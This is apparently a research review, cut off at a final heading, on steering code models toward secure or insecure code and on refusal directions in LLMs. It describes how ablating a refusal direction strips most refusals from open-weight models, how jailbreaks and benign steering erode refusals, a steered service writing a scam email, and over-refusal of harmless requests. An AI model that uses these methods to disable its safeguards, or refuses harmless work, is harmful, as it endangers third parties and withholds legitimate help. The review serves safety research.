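Wendlinger and colleagues say that steering towards insecure code has a larger effect than steering towards secure code. They base this on a multiple-choice test of Llama 3.1, in which subtracting the security direction changed more of the model's choices than adding it did. The generation results are less consistent. In the table above, only the scores of Mistral and StarCoder2 fell more with steering towards insecure code than they rose with steering towards secure code. Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama scored slightly higher when steered towards insecure code than without steering.

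Those scores combine security with correctness, which could hide an effect on security. In four of the six models, steering towards insecure code lowered the share of distinct, compilable programs without detected flaws by more than steering towards secure code raised it. CodeLlama's share rose from 69.2 per cent to 72.0 when steered towards secure code and fell to 61.3 when steered towards insecure code. The two Llama models still barely changed when steered towards insecure code.

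The best evidence for the claim comes from cryptography. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, steered five models as they wrote code that calls cryptographic functions, for instance to encrypt a file or generate a random key. In every model, the reversed direction lowered the share of secure outputs by more than the forward direction raised it. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 62.1 per cent to 77.1 with the forward direction and fell to 33.2 with the reversed one. Part of that drop may be general damage, since fewer of the steered programs were valid. For Qwen2.5-Coder, however, the share rose from 64.2 per cent to 69.5 and fell to 50.4 with no loss of validity.

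A model that starts above 50 per cent can fall further than it can rise, so some asymmetry is expected. DeepSeek-Coder gained 6.9 of a possible 38.1 points and lost 11.1 of a possible 61.9, which is 18 per cent of the possible change in both cases. The reversed direction still had the larger effect in the other four models when measured this way.

For other tasks the imbalance disappears or reverses. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) steered a model as it judged whether code was vulnerable, and found it easier to change the verdict from vulnerable to safe than from safe to vulnerable. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* steered two Qwen code models along a correctness direction. Adding the direction improved their pass rates by up to 15.6 and 11.0 per cent, and subtracting it lowered them by up to 12.9 and 11.7 per cent. The claim holds fairly well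 for cryptographic code, but there is little reason to treat it as a general rule.

### Why would a model write a flaw it can recognise?

Sandoval's explanation, drawn from a study he summarises, is that the security signal is present from the model's early layers but has no effect until the final one, where it is outweighed by pressure to produce fluent code in the expected format. He calls this the format-reliability gap. Adding a separate steering direction for each type of vulnerability at that layer reduced insecure code by up to 74 per cent.

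Other work also finds a change near the output. Melo and colleagues' vulnerability direction stayed almost the same through most of the model, but its cosine similarity with the final layer's direction was about zero. The share of pairs in the right order also fell to 70 per cent at the final layer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (*DeepGuard*, 2026) likewise argue that signs of vulnerability become harder to detect near the output. But they think the signs are spread over several layers, and their training method, which draws on these layers, produced on average 11.9 per cent more code that was both secure and correct than strong alternatives did.

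These findings don't show that other signals override security in the final layer. The last layers turn the model's computations into a prediction of the next token, so many concepts may change form there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that five unrelated families of concepts in Gemma 2 became readable at the output only in late layers, although a more flexible classifier could detect them much earlier. Wendlinger and colleagues' results also fit poorly with a failure confined to the last layer, because adding their direction in late layers hardly affected Llama 3.1's choices. That evidence is inconclusive because the test used multiple-choice questions rather than code generation. Sandoval lists other architectures and model sizes as an open question, and in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026) expects that other unsafe behaviours will not always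 be confined to one layer.

Yan and Yao offer a different explanation, in which the parts of the model where a flaw is easy to read are not the parts that determine whether the model writes it. They studied attention heads, the components of each layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. For each head, they asked how well a classifier could tell safe from vulnerable code from the head's output. They then switched the head off and measured

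$$\Delta_h = \big[\ell_h(\text{safe}) - \ell_h(\text{vulnerable})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{safe}) - \ell(\text{vulnerable})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a program, and $\ell_h$ is the same quantity with head *h* switched off. In the SQL example, a negative $\Delta_h$ would mean that without the head the model favours the parameterised query less, so the head was promoting safe code.

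The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero for all five weakness types, and the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th for readability, depending on the type. But Yan and Yao switched off only the 256 most readable of the model's 1,024 heads. A correlation across all the heads could easily disappear within that top quarter, so the result shows that readability is a poor guide among the most readable heads, not that it is useless overall.

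The steering results were also mixed. Without steering, 54.9 per cent of Llama 3.1's programs in one test allowed cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Steering the most readable heads only reduced this to 52.9 per cent, while steering the heads with the largest effects reduced it to 17.6 per cent. The two methods worked about equally well against unsafe deserialisation, where loading stored data can run hidden code, reducing the rate from 64.7 per cent to 23.5 and 19.6 per cent.

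Yan and Yao's explanation seems the more useful of the two because it doesn't require security to compete with something else and lose. A model can contain information about a flaw even if the components that choose the next token make little use of it. Both explanations could still be true, since a signal could be underused in the middle of the model and lost at the end.

Part of the difficulty may also be that secure code often requires adding something. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) asked models to repair insecure programs, and they succeeded 77 per cent of the time. In 16 per cent of repairs, the model removed the insecure pattern without replacing it with the secure one, for instance by deleting the MD5 call and storing the password as plain text. In those cases the model evidently recognised the problem, or at least the suspicious function.

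In *Broken by Default* (2026), explicit security instructions reduced the average vulnerability rate of five models only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, and one model got slightly worse, which suggests that models need more than a reminder. Training a model to think about security before it writes looks more promising. *SecPI* (2026) gives an example from a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in text before answering, after such training. When the model was writing a greeting function, its reasoning first focused on the size of a buffer. After rereading the task, it recognised that the greeting would appear on a web page and added protection against cross-site scripting. Before the training, it had written the function without this protection. This fits the idea that the model already had the knowledge but didn't use it, although the training may also have taught it something new.

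### One security direction or many?

Lu and colleagues found a more complicated structure than the single concept of secure code suggested by Wendlinger and colleagues' high similarities between languages. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, each pair differing in one cryptographic decision, such as key length or the source of random numbers, and computed a direction for each kind of repair. Directions for the same repair in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model, while those for different repairs in the same language averaged only 0.10 to 0.13. Lengthening a key and replacing a random-number generator are therefore quite different changes inside the model, even though both make the code more secure.

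The repairs still had enough in common for one direction to help with all of them. Lu and colleagues gave every repair equal weight and looked for a direction shared by repairs for as many kinds of mistake as possible. This direction raised the share of secure outputs by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points. When they calculated it without the kind of mistake being tested, the gain was still 3.9 to 13.2 points.

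Lu and colleagues also rebuilt Wendlinger and colleagues' direction and Sandoval's for cryptographic code. Wendlinger and colleagues' method improved security by 0.3 to 13.4 points, and Sandoval's by 0.2 to 4.9. This is not a fair test of Sandoval's explanation, because Lu and colleagues applied all three directions at the same layer, around the middle of the model or somewhat later, while Sandoval's repair should be applied where the signal gets lost.

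### Code that is secure and works

Steering towards security can break programs, as stronger steering did with Llama 3.1. Yan and Yao therefore added a second direction, computed from pairs of secure programs in which only one program worked. They applied each direction at the heads that mattered most for it. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 as percentages.

| Weakness | Vulnerable, unsteered | Vulnerable, steered | Correct, unsteered | Correct, steered |
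|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 61.4 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 60.8 |

The first two rows are impressive, but steering hardly helped with path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and it made the code much less correct. Yan and Yao point out that the fixes for unsafe deserialisation were similar, so averaging them gave a clear direction. They also chose the steering settings on the same 51 to 70 questions per weakness that they used for testing, so the table shows the method's best case. With settings chosen on separate data, steering still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses.

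Correctness may be harder to find inside a model than security. The F1 score of 0.821 for predicting incorrect code, from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, sounds like good evidence that the model recognises its mistakes. The SAE feature behind it flagged 98.5 per cent of incorrect programs, and 70.3 per cent of the programs it flagged were indeed incorrect. But the model solved only 29.9 per cent of the problems in the first place. An alarm that flagged every program would catch all the errors and be right about 70.1 per cent of the time, for an F1 score of

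$$\frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} \approx 0.824$$

The feature does no better than this. Its AUROC of about 0.6 is a more informative measure, and suggests a weak signal.

In the same study, the researchers also removed a feature they had used to steer the model towards correct code. Afterwards, 83.6 per cent of previously correct programs failed, compared with 19.0 per cent when they removed an unrelated feature. Some of the failed programs were empty or contained only comments, so the model may need the feature to write code at all, rather than to get it right.

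## What inside a model makes it refuse?

Steering along a refusal direction can turn a model that refuses nearly every harmful request into one that answers most of them, whereas steering along a security direction changed the share of good programs by only a few percentage points. Arditi and colleagues showed this effect on refusals in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at many places inside the model. From these candidate directions, they chose the one that had the largest effect on refusals in a separate set of requests while changing little else, and called it the model's *refusal direction*.

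Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma normally lists things like flexibility and less back pain. With the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that the poses can strain the body.

Ablating the direction had the opposite effect. Without steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablation removed most of those refusals. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic barely changed, but they did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If a model's weights are public, anyone who has them can make the change permanent.

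### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary for refusal (the model doesn't refuse without it) and sufficient (adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests).

The yoga experiment directly supports the claim that the direction is sufficient for refusal, but it doesn't show that ordinary refusals arise the same way. Some separate evidence that they do comes from a small Qwen model, whose activations extended much further along the direction on 128 harmful requests than on harmless ones. Appending a nonsense string that gets this model to comply reduced the activations on harmful requests to about the harmless level, while random strings of the same length had little effect. So the direction also tracks refusals without steering, at least in this one model and with this one string.

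The evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal is more uneven. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen models with the direction removed complied 78 to 84 per cent of the time. Llama 2 models complied only 4 to 23 per cent of the time when given Meta's default instructions, which contain explicit safety guidelines. Such instructions can evidently preserve many refusals after the direction is removed. The researchers thought the wording didn't fully explain the difference between the model families, and that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to instructions of this type.

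Neither test can show that there is only one such direction. Two switches wired in series are each necessary to light a lamp, and two wired in parallel are each sufficient, so testing one switch doesn't reveal whether there are others. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction because it worked, and they call their paper an existence proof. They also say they don't know what the direction means, and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

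Many components can also contribute to a single direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced the refusal direction in four models to the components that write it into the residual stream. Between 28 and 48 per cent of the upstream components accounted for nearly all of the steering effect. In two of the models, the remaining components could produce a weaker version of the effect.

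### Different directions that steer alike

Models decline requests for many reasons, such as lacking a capability or essential information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes, while others concerned incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

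In Gemma 2, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for refusals over missing information or missing capabilities formed another. Joad and colleagues conclude that there is no universal refusal direction.

The middling similarities are hard to interpret, though, because most of the directions start from the same average over harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of refused request were as far from each other as each was from that harmless average, the three averages would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then be 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. A value near 0.5 therefore doesn't require a common refusal component, and the steering experiments are better evidence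 of one.

For those experiments, the team chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Steering Gemma 2 along any of the 11 directions made it refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama 3 and an older Qwen model behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect in Llama 3 and almost none in Qwen.

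A model steered strongly enough to refuse nearly everything will have about the same refusal rate whichever direction is used. At lower strengths, where the results are more informative, refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together, though a little more slowly for directions unrelated to safety. The wording of the refusals differed by direction. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and directions from safety refusals produced warnings about harm or illegality.

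Ablation showed the differences between the directions much more clearly. Ablating any one of the 11 removed at most 14 per cent of Gemma 2's refusals on a pooled set of requests, between 14 and 39 per cent of Llama 3's, and between 1 and 74 per cent of Qwen's. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds removed 70 to 87 per cent, depending on the model.

Simple geometry can explain why the directions act alike when added but not when ablated. Suppose that refusals depend on a shared direction *s*, and that a researcher has found a direction *r* whose cosine similarity with *s* is 0.5, both of length 1. Adding two units of *r* also adds one unit along *s*, so *r* works as well as *s* if the researcher pushes twice as hard. Ablation has no strength to turn up. If an activation contains an amount *a* of *s*, the amount left after ablating *r* is

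$$s \cdot \big(a s - (r \cdot a s)\, r\big) = a - 0.25a = 0.75a$$

so three quarters of the signal survives. Many directions can then induce refusals while few can remove them.

The result for the mixed direction contradicts the idea that any direction derived from harmful requests captures all refusals, but a single direction still removed most of them. Joad and colleagues see it as evidence that refusals share a substantial component, with other components that vary by the kind of refusal.

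### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, made a more direct case against a single direction. They didn't average activations. They let an optimisation procedure search for directions that cause refusals when added and remove them when ablated, with little effect on harmless answers. Then they looked for whole regions in which every direction does this. Their regions are cones, built from *N* perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

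$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

where at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would push against refusal.

The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the dimension grew, more of the directions inside the cone had only a weak effect. The larger Qwen models supported larger cones than the smaller ones did.

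Five perpendicular directions may reflect fewer than five mechanisms. When the researchers ablated one direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. The layers in between transform the activations, so a change along one direction can spread into another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test. Two directions are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

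Several directions came close to meeting this condition, both with one another and with the difference in means, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. Ablating several of them together removed more refusals than ablating one. This is the best evidence so far that refusal depends on partly separate mechanisms, because ablating a second direction for the same mechanism should have no further effect.

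An optimiser can find directions that work but that the model itself doesn't use. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one independent direction by searching for text that would weaken it. They found some, and it made the model comply with 36 per cent of harmful requests, so at least that direction responds to ordinary input. But they trained all the directions towards the same example answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

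### Recognising harm and refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups reflects both harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

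Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer lay near other harmful requests. At the end of the full prompt, after the fixed tokens that follow every request, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request lay near harmless ones that the model answered. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

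Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions do different things. The team therefore asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers infer that only the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request.

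The test is more convincing for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. In the comments under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's post about the study, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may mediate refusal in a shallow way, by bringing out words that express it. An example in Zhao and colleagues' slides is consistent with this: for a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that bomb-making is harmless. If the direction just favours negative words, it would produce "No" for the cake as well, whatever the model's assessment. Gemma's warning about yoga sounds like a changed assessment, but it is also inconclusive, because a model that has begun to refuse has to continue with some reason.

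Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the question test on newer models with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33 per cent of the answers in a Qwen 2.5 model. In Llama 3.1 it flipped 23 per cent at first, but none in a follow-up that matched the direction's strength to that of random directions. The separation between harmfulness and refusal has more support, as *HARC* (2026) also describes them as separable directions.

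Harmfulness and refusal directions also seem to develop at different times. An exploratory post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model a little. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, with the direction that the same requests gave before any safety training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, well above chance but low.

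He then tested what information OLMo 3's refusals depend on. Using 42 pairs of matched requests, he copied part of the activation from one request to the other and measured how far this moved the model towards refusing and how far it moved the model's moral judgement of the request. Copying only the part along 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. OLMo 3's refusals therefore seem to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and on other things outside the moral directions, though with so few pairs the gap between judgement and refusal isn't statistically reliable. OLMo 3 is also an odd model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests in one test. Llama 3.1 didn't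 show the gap, as the moral directions reproduced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. It compared harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered, and found a direction that was nearly unrelated to harm (0.06). This direction only weakly predicted whether the model would refuse, and steering along it barely changed the decision. So the decision to refuse may not have a usable direction of its own once harm is held fixed. If so, much of the effect of the refusal direction found in ordinary data would come from the harm signal mixed into it.

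### Harm features and refusal features

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for the step from recognizing harm to refusing. When Claude 3 Sonnet refused the drug question, a general harm feature contributed most to the word "cannot", but that was only one refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 across seven categories of harmful request. They began with features close to the refusal direction and kept those that affected refusal most. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Others appeared only in some categories and seemed to represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

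The shared features had much more influence on whether the model refused. In Llama, suppressing the category-specific ones alone did little. Yeo and colleagues therefore treated the shared features as refusal features and the specific ones as harm features, and tested whether harm drives refusal:

| | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in refusal features when harm features are suppressed | 48% | 51% |
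| Fall in refusal features when random features are suppressed | 5% | 19% |

The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features, so the difference isn't due to the number of features. Harm features feed into refusal features. But about half of the refusal signal remained, so either it also has other sources or the researchers missed some of the harm features. The second is quite likely because they searched only near the refusal direction.

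The same features help to explain some *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests disguised as harmless ones with plainly worded versions. When the disguise worked, refusal features were 73 per cent weaker in Gemma and 40 per cent weaker in Llama, while harm features were 49 per cent weaker in Gemma and 10 per cent weaker in Llama. Llama's harm features therefore stayed mostly active on requests it answered, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without hiding the harm from the model. In Gemma, the disguise also hid much of the harm.

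Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that refusal also has backup features. These were inactive on a harmful request until the researchers suppressed other features, and then helped the model keep refusing. Suppressing features one at a time will therefore underestimate how many are involved in refusal.

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to explain why their 11 directions steer so similarly. They found a small core of features shared across kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. Directions built from each kind's top features induced refusals much as the original directions had, while random features had weaker, less regular effects. Some core features had no single obvious meaning, and the same feature seemed to represent harm in one set of requests and a missing capability in another.

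Part of the core mechanism behind refusal may concern how refusals begin. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied a model that sometimes declined to answer and sometimes answered wrongly. Several features made up the direction for declining, but only one accounted for its causal effect, and that feature made opening words such as "As" more likely. Because the study compared declining with answering wrongly, the finding may not apply to harmful requests. It fits the suspicion that some of what researchers call refusal is a habit of starting a reply in a certain way.

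### The same direction in other languages

A refusal direction computed from requests in one language also affects refusal in others, which suggests that refusal does not depend on particular words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages and tested models on 572 harmful requests in each. Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in all the languages. Ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests usually raised compliance in the other languages to nearly 90 per cent or more. Adding a direction computed from English, German or Thai requests brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

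The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable. Their similarity also rules out the simplest explanation, that the direction only promotes an English apology. The direction could still only promote the words that begin a refusal in whichever language is being used.

Yoruba was the exception. Even without steering, the three main models answered 57 to 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction to Gemma 2 only halved its rate, from 58 to 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that the models have a common refusal direction but don't separate harmful from harmless requests clearly enough outside English to trigger it. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. For Llama 3.1 the figures are:

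| Language | Harmful requests answered, unsteered | Separation score |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the best separation and the fewest failures, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba has a higher separation score than German, even though the model answers harmful requests in Yoruba more than 20 times as often as in German. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to how tightly its harmful requests cluster. Separation measured this way explains at best part of the failures, and the model may fail to refuse some Yoruba requests simply because it barely understands them.

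### The account that fits best

Refusal seems to happen in two stages. Many representations of what is wrong with a request, which differ between kinds of harm and kinds of problem, feed into a smaller set of shared refusal features, and these make the model begin and continue a refusal. The average effect of the shared features lies largely along one direction. That is why Arditi and colleagues could find it with a simple subtraction, why it carries over between languages, and why quite different directions induce refusals when added. Multiple routes to refusal and backup features would explain why ablating a badly chosen direction leaves many refusals in place. On this account, a single direction is enough to control refusal in many models, but the process that produces refusal is more complicated.

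It is still unclear how separate the routes to refusal are. Wollschläger and colleagues take their independent directions to be distinct mechanisms, while the shared core that Joad and colleagues found suggests variations on a single mechanism. Wollschläger's team searched for any direction that controls refusal, whereas Joad's team looked for features active in real refusals. Nobody has checked whether the independent directions correspond to different SAE features.

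Researchers also disagree about the final decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues describe refusal as a step that follows the recognition of harm, but *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* looked for a single direction for that step and found none. They could both be right if the decision is spread over many weak signals that add up to a clear direction only when the prompts being compared also differ in harmfulness. The signals that feed into the decision also vary between models, for example between OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1.

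Most of these studies read activations just before the answer begins, but a reasoning model's refusal also depends partly on the text it has just written. Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the start of an analysis that presented harmless requests as harmful, and it refused all seven requests he tried. None of the experiments used a model with more than 72 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to larger commercial models.

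## Why can steering for a harmless purpose weaken refusals?

Steering a model for a purpose unrelated to safety, such as getting shorter answers or a consistent format, can still make it answer harmful requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards shorter answers and gave it harmful requests, both plain and in six kinds of jailbreak. Its average harmful compliance rate rose from 24.5 to 32.5 per cent.

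### Steering for format and helpfulness

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) consider the case where a company steers its own model and its users can only send text. They steered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma for two purposes. To make the models answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, they used the difference in mean activations between questions with and without a request for JSON. To make the models more helpful, they paired harmless instructions with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of an answer, and steered from refusing towards answering.

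Both kinds of steering worked as intended. The share of valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points, and Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18 to 1 per cent. But on 400 harmful requests, helpfulness steering also raised Llama 3's compliance rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent, and JSON steering raised Llama 2's from 0 to 11.5 per cent. An automated jailbreak's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 77 per cent without steering to 89 per cent with JSON steering and 95 per cent with helpfulness steering.

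The helpfulness result is not very surprising. The examples were harmless, but the direction still runs from refusing to answering, so it is probably close to a reversed refusal direction. The JSON result is more interesting because a file format has no bearing on harm. Xiong and colleagues explain it by the first few words of the reply, which usually determine whether a safety-trained model refuses or answers. Both kinds of steering changed the model's word probabilities most in these first words. A reply that opens with a bracket can't open with "I'm sorry", and the model then tends to continue what it has started.

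Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. On a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations, about 61 per cent of harmful requests ended up on the harmless side with helpfulness steering, and 58 per cent with JSON steering. The map is weaker evidence, because these shares are almost equal but the two kinds of steering had different effects on refusals. On another set of harmful requests, helpfulness steering cut Llama 3's refusal rate from 86 to 30 per cent, while JSON steering only cut it to 83 per cent. A second judge put the three rates at 25, 11 and 23 per cent, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. Xiong and colleagues treat the map as an illustration.

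### Steering against over-refusal

A model that refuses to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play is being needlessly cautious, and steering is an obvious way to fix this. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried five methods on four models. They wanted to keep the refusals of truly harmful requests, so they included such refusals among the examples that the models were steered towards. These are the results for the difference in means, in per cent before and after steering:

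| Model | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would conclude that the steering was fairly safe, because the damage shows up mainly with jailbreaks. Including refusals as a precaution seems to have helped little, since the results were similar without them.

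Goyal and Daumé found that the activations on jailbroken requests lie close to those on harmless ones, as expected, since a jailbreak is meant to disguise a request. Steering that makes the model answer requests that merely look harmful may therefore also make it answer harmful requests that look harmless. Some loss of refusals would then be hard to avoid with any steering that changes every request's activations in the same way, because the model already has trouble telling the two kinds of request apart. Methods that reduced over-refusal more also tended to lose more protection against jailbreaks, with some exceptions.

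One of the five methods was designed to avoid this problem. It takes a direction for over-refusal, removes the component along an estimate of the refusal direction (the one separating harmful from harmless requests), and ablates the rest. Safe replies to jailbreaks still fell by 25 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 9 to 12 points in the other models, so removing that component is not enough to make the ablation safe.

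### Random directions and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions. In the paper's revised version of February 2026, this raised harmful compliance from 0 per cent to between 1 and 13 per cent. The first version reported 2 to 27 per cent, and its main tests used stronger steering. The judge model counted incoherent replies as safe, so they don't explain the increase. When people checked 100 of the responses that the judge had labelled harmful, they agreed on 94.

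The team then compared random directions with 1,000 SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 harmful requests. The average harmful compliance rate was 4.6 per cent for both. SAE features had done 1 to 4 points worse than random directions in exploratory tests on a single request, but the larger test suggests that directions with a meaning are, on average, neither safer nor more dangerous than random ones.

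Of the 1,000 features, 817 undid at least one refusal, and many of these had harmless meanings. One stood for "brand identity", which a company might well want to strengthen in marketing copy. Korznikov and colleagues tried steering with this feature on a public service that lets customers steer Llama 3.1, using the service's default settings. The model first refused to write a scam email and then wrote it, and it presented other harmful answers as fiction.

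The figure of 817 sounds worse than it is, because each feature had 100 chances to undo a refusal. If every feature had the same 4.6 per cent chance on every request, the share that undid at least one would be

$$1 - 0.954^{100} \approx 0.99$$

or about 990 of the 1,000. The actual number is clearly lower, so the risk must be unevenly spread between features. Indeed, 183 of them undid no refusals, while the worst undid 35. This means that something about particular directions still needs explaining. It also makes features hard to screen. A feature that had undone a refusal in one category of request was often hardly more likely than average to undo one in another, so passing a short test doesn't show that a feature is safe.

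### The overlap explanation

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, propose a simple explanation. A steering vector is the list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations. If the vector *v* happens to point partly against the refusal direction $\hat{r}$, adding *m* times the vector changes the refusal component of the activation by

$$m\,(\hat{r} \cdot v)$$

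which is negative, so the model becomes less inclined to refuse. The purpose of the steering doesn't matter on this account, only the angle.

Researchers built vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy and a wish to survive, and used them to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers added simple adversarial prompts, such as an instruction not to use the usual wording of a refusal, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others.

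A trait's name was not a reliable guide to whether steering towards it made models less safe. Steering towards sycophancy, openness or awareness of being a text model generally increased harmful compliance, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or opposing LGBTQ rights reduced it. The angle between a trait's vector and the refusal direction fits these results much better than its name does. Vectors that weakened refusals had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction, and those that strengthened refusals had a positive one. With one of the adversarial prompts, the cosine similarity explained at least 85 per cent of the variance between traits in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained almost none with that prompt, but 66 per cent on plain requests and 88 per cent with the other adversarial prompt.

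Each of these correlations is based on only nine vectors, but two other results support the explanation. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on refusals. The angle also predicted over-refusal in the two cases that Li and colleagues examined in the Qwen models. The vector most opposed to the refusal direction made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and one aligned with it made them refuse many more.

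They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, but this is less certain. The effect per unit of cosine similarity grew with model size under adversarial prompts, but not across the four Qwen models on plain requests. The vectors were also not scaled to the same length, and a longer vector has a larger effect at the same angle, so differences in length may explain some of the growth.

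### Can both findings be right?

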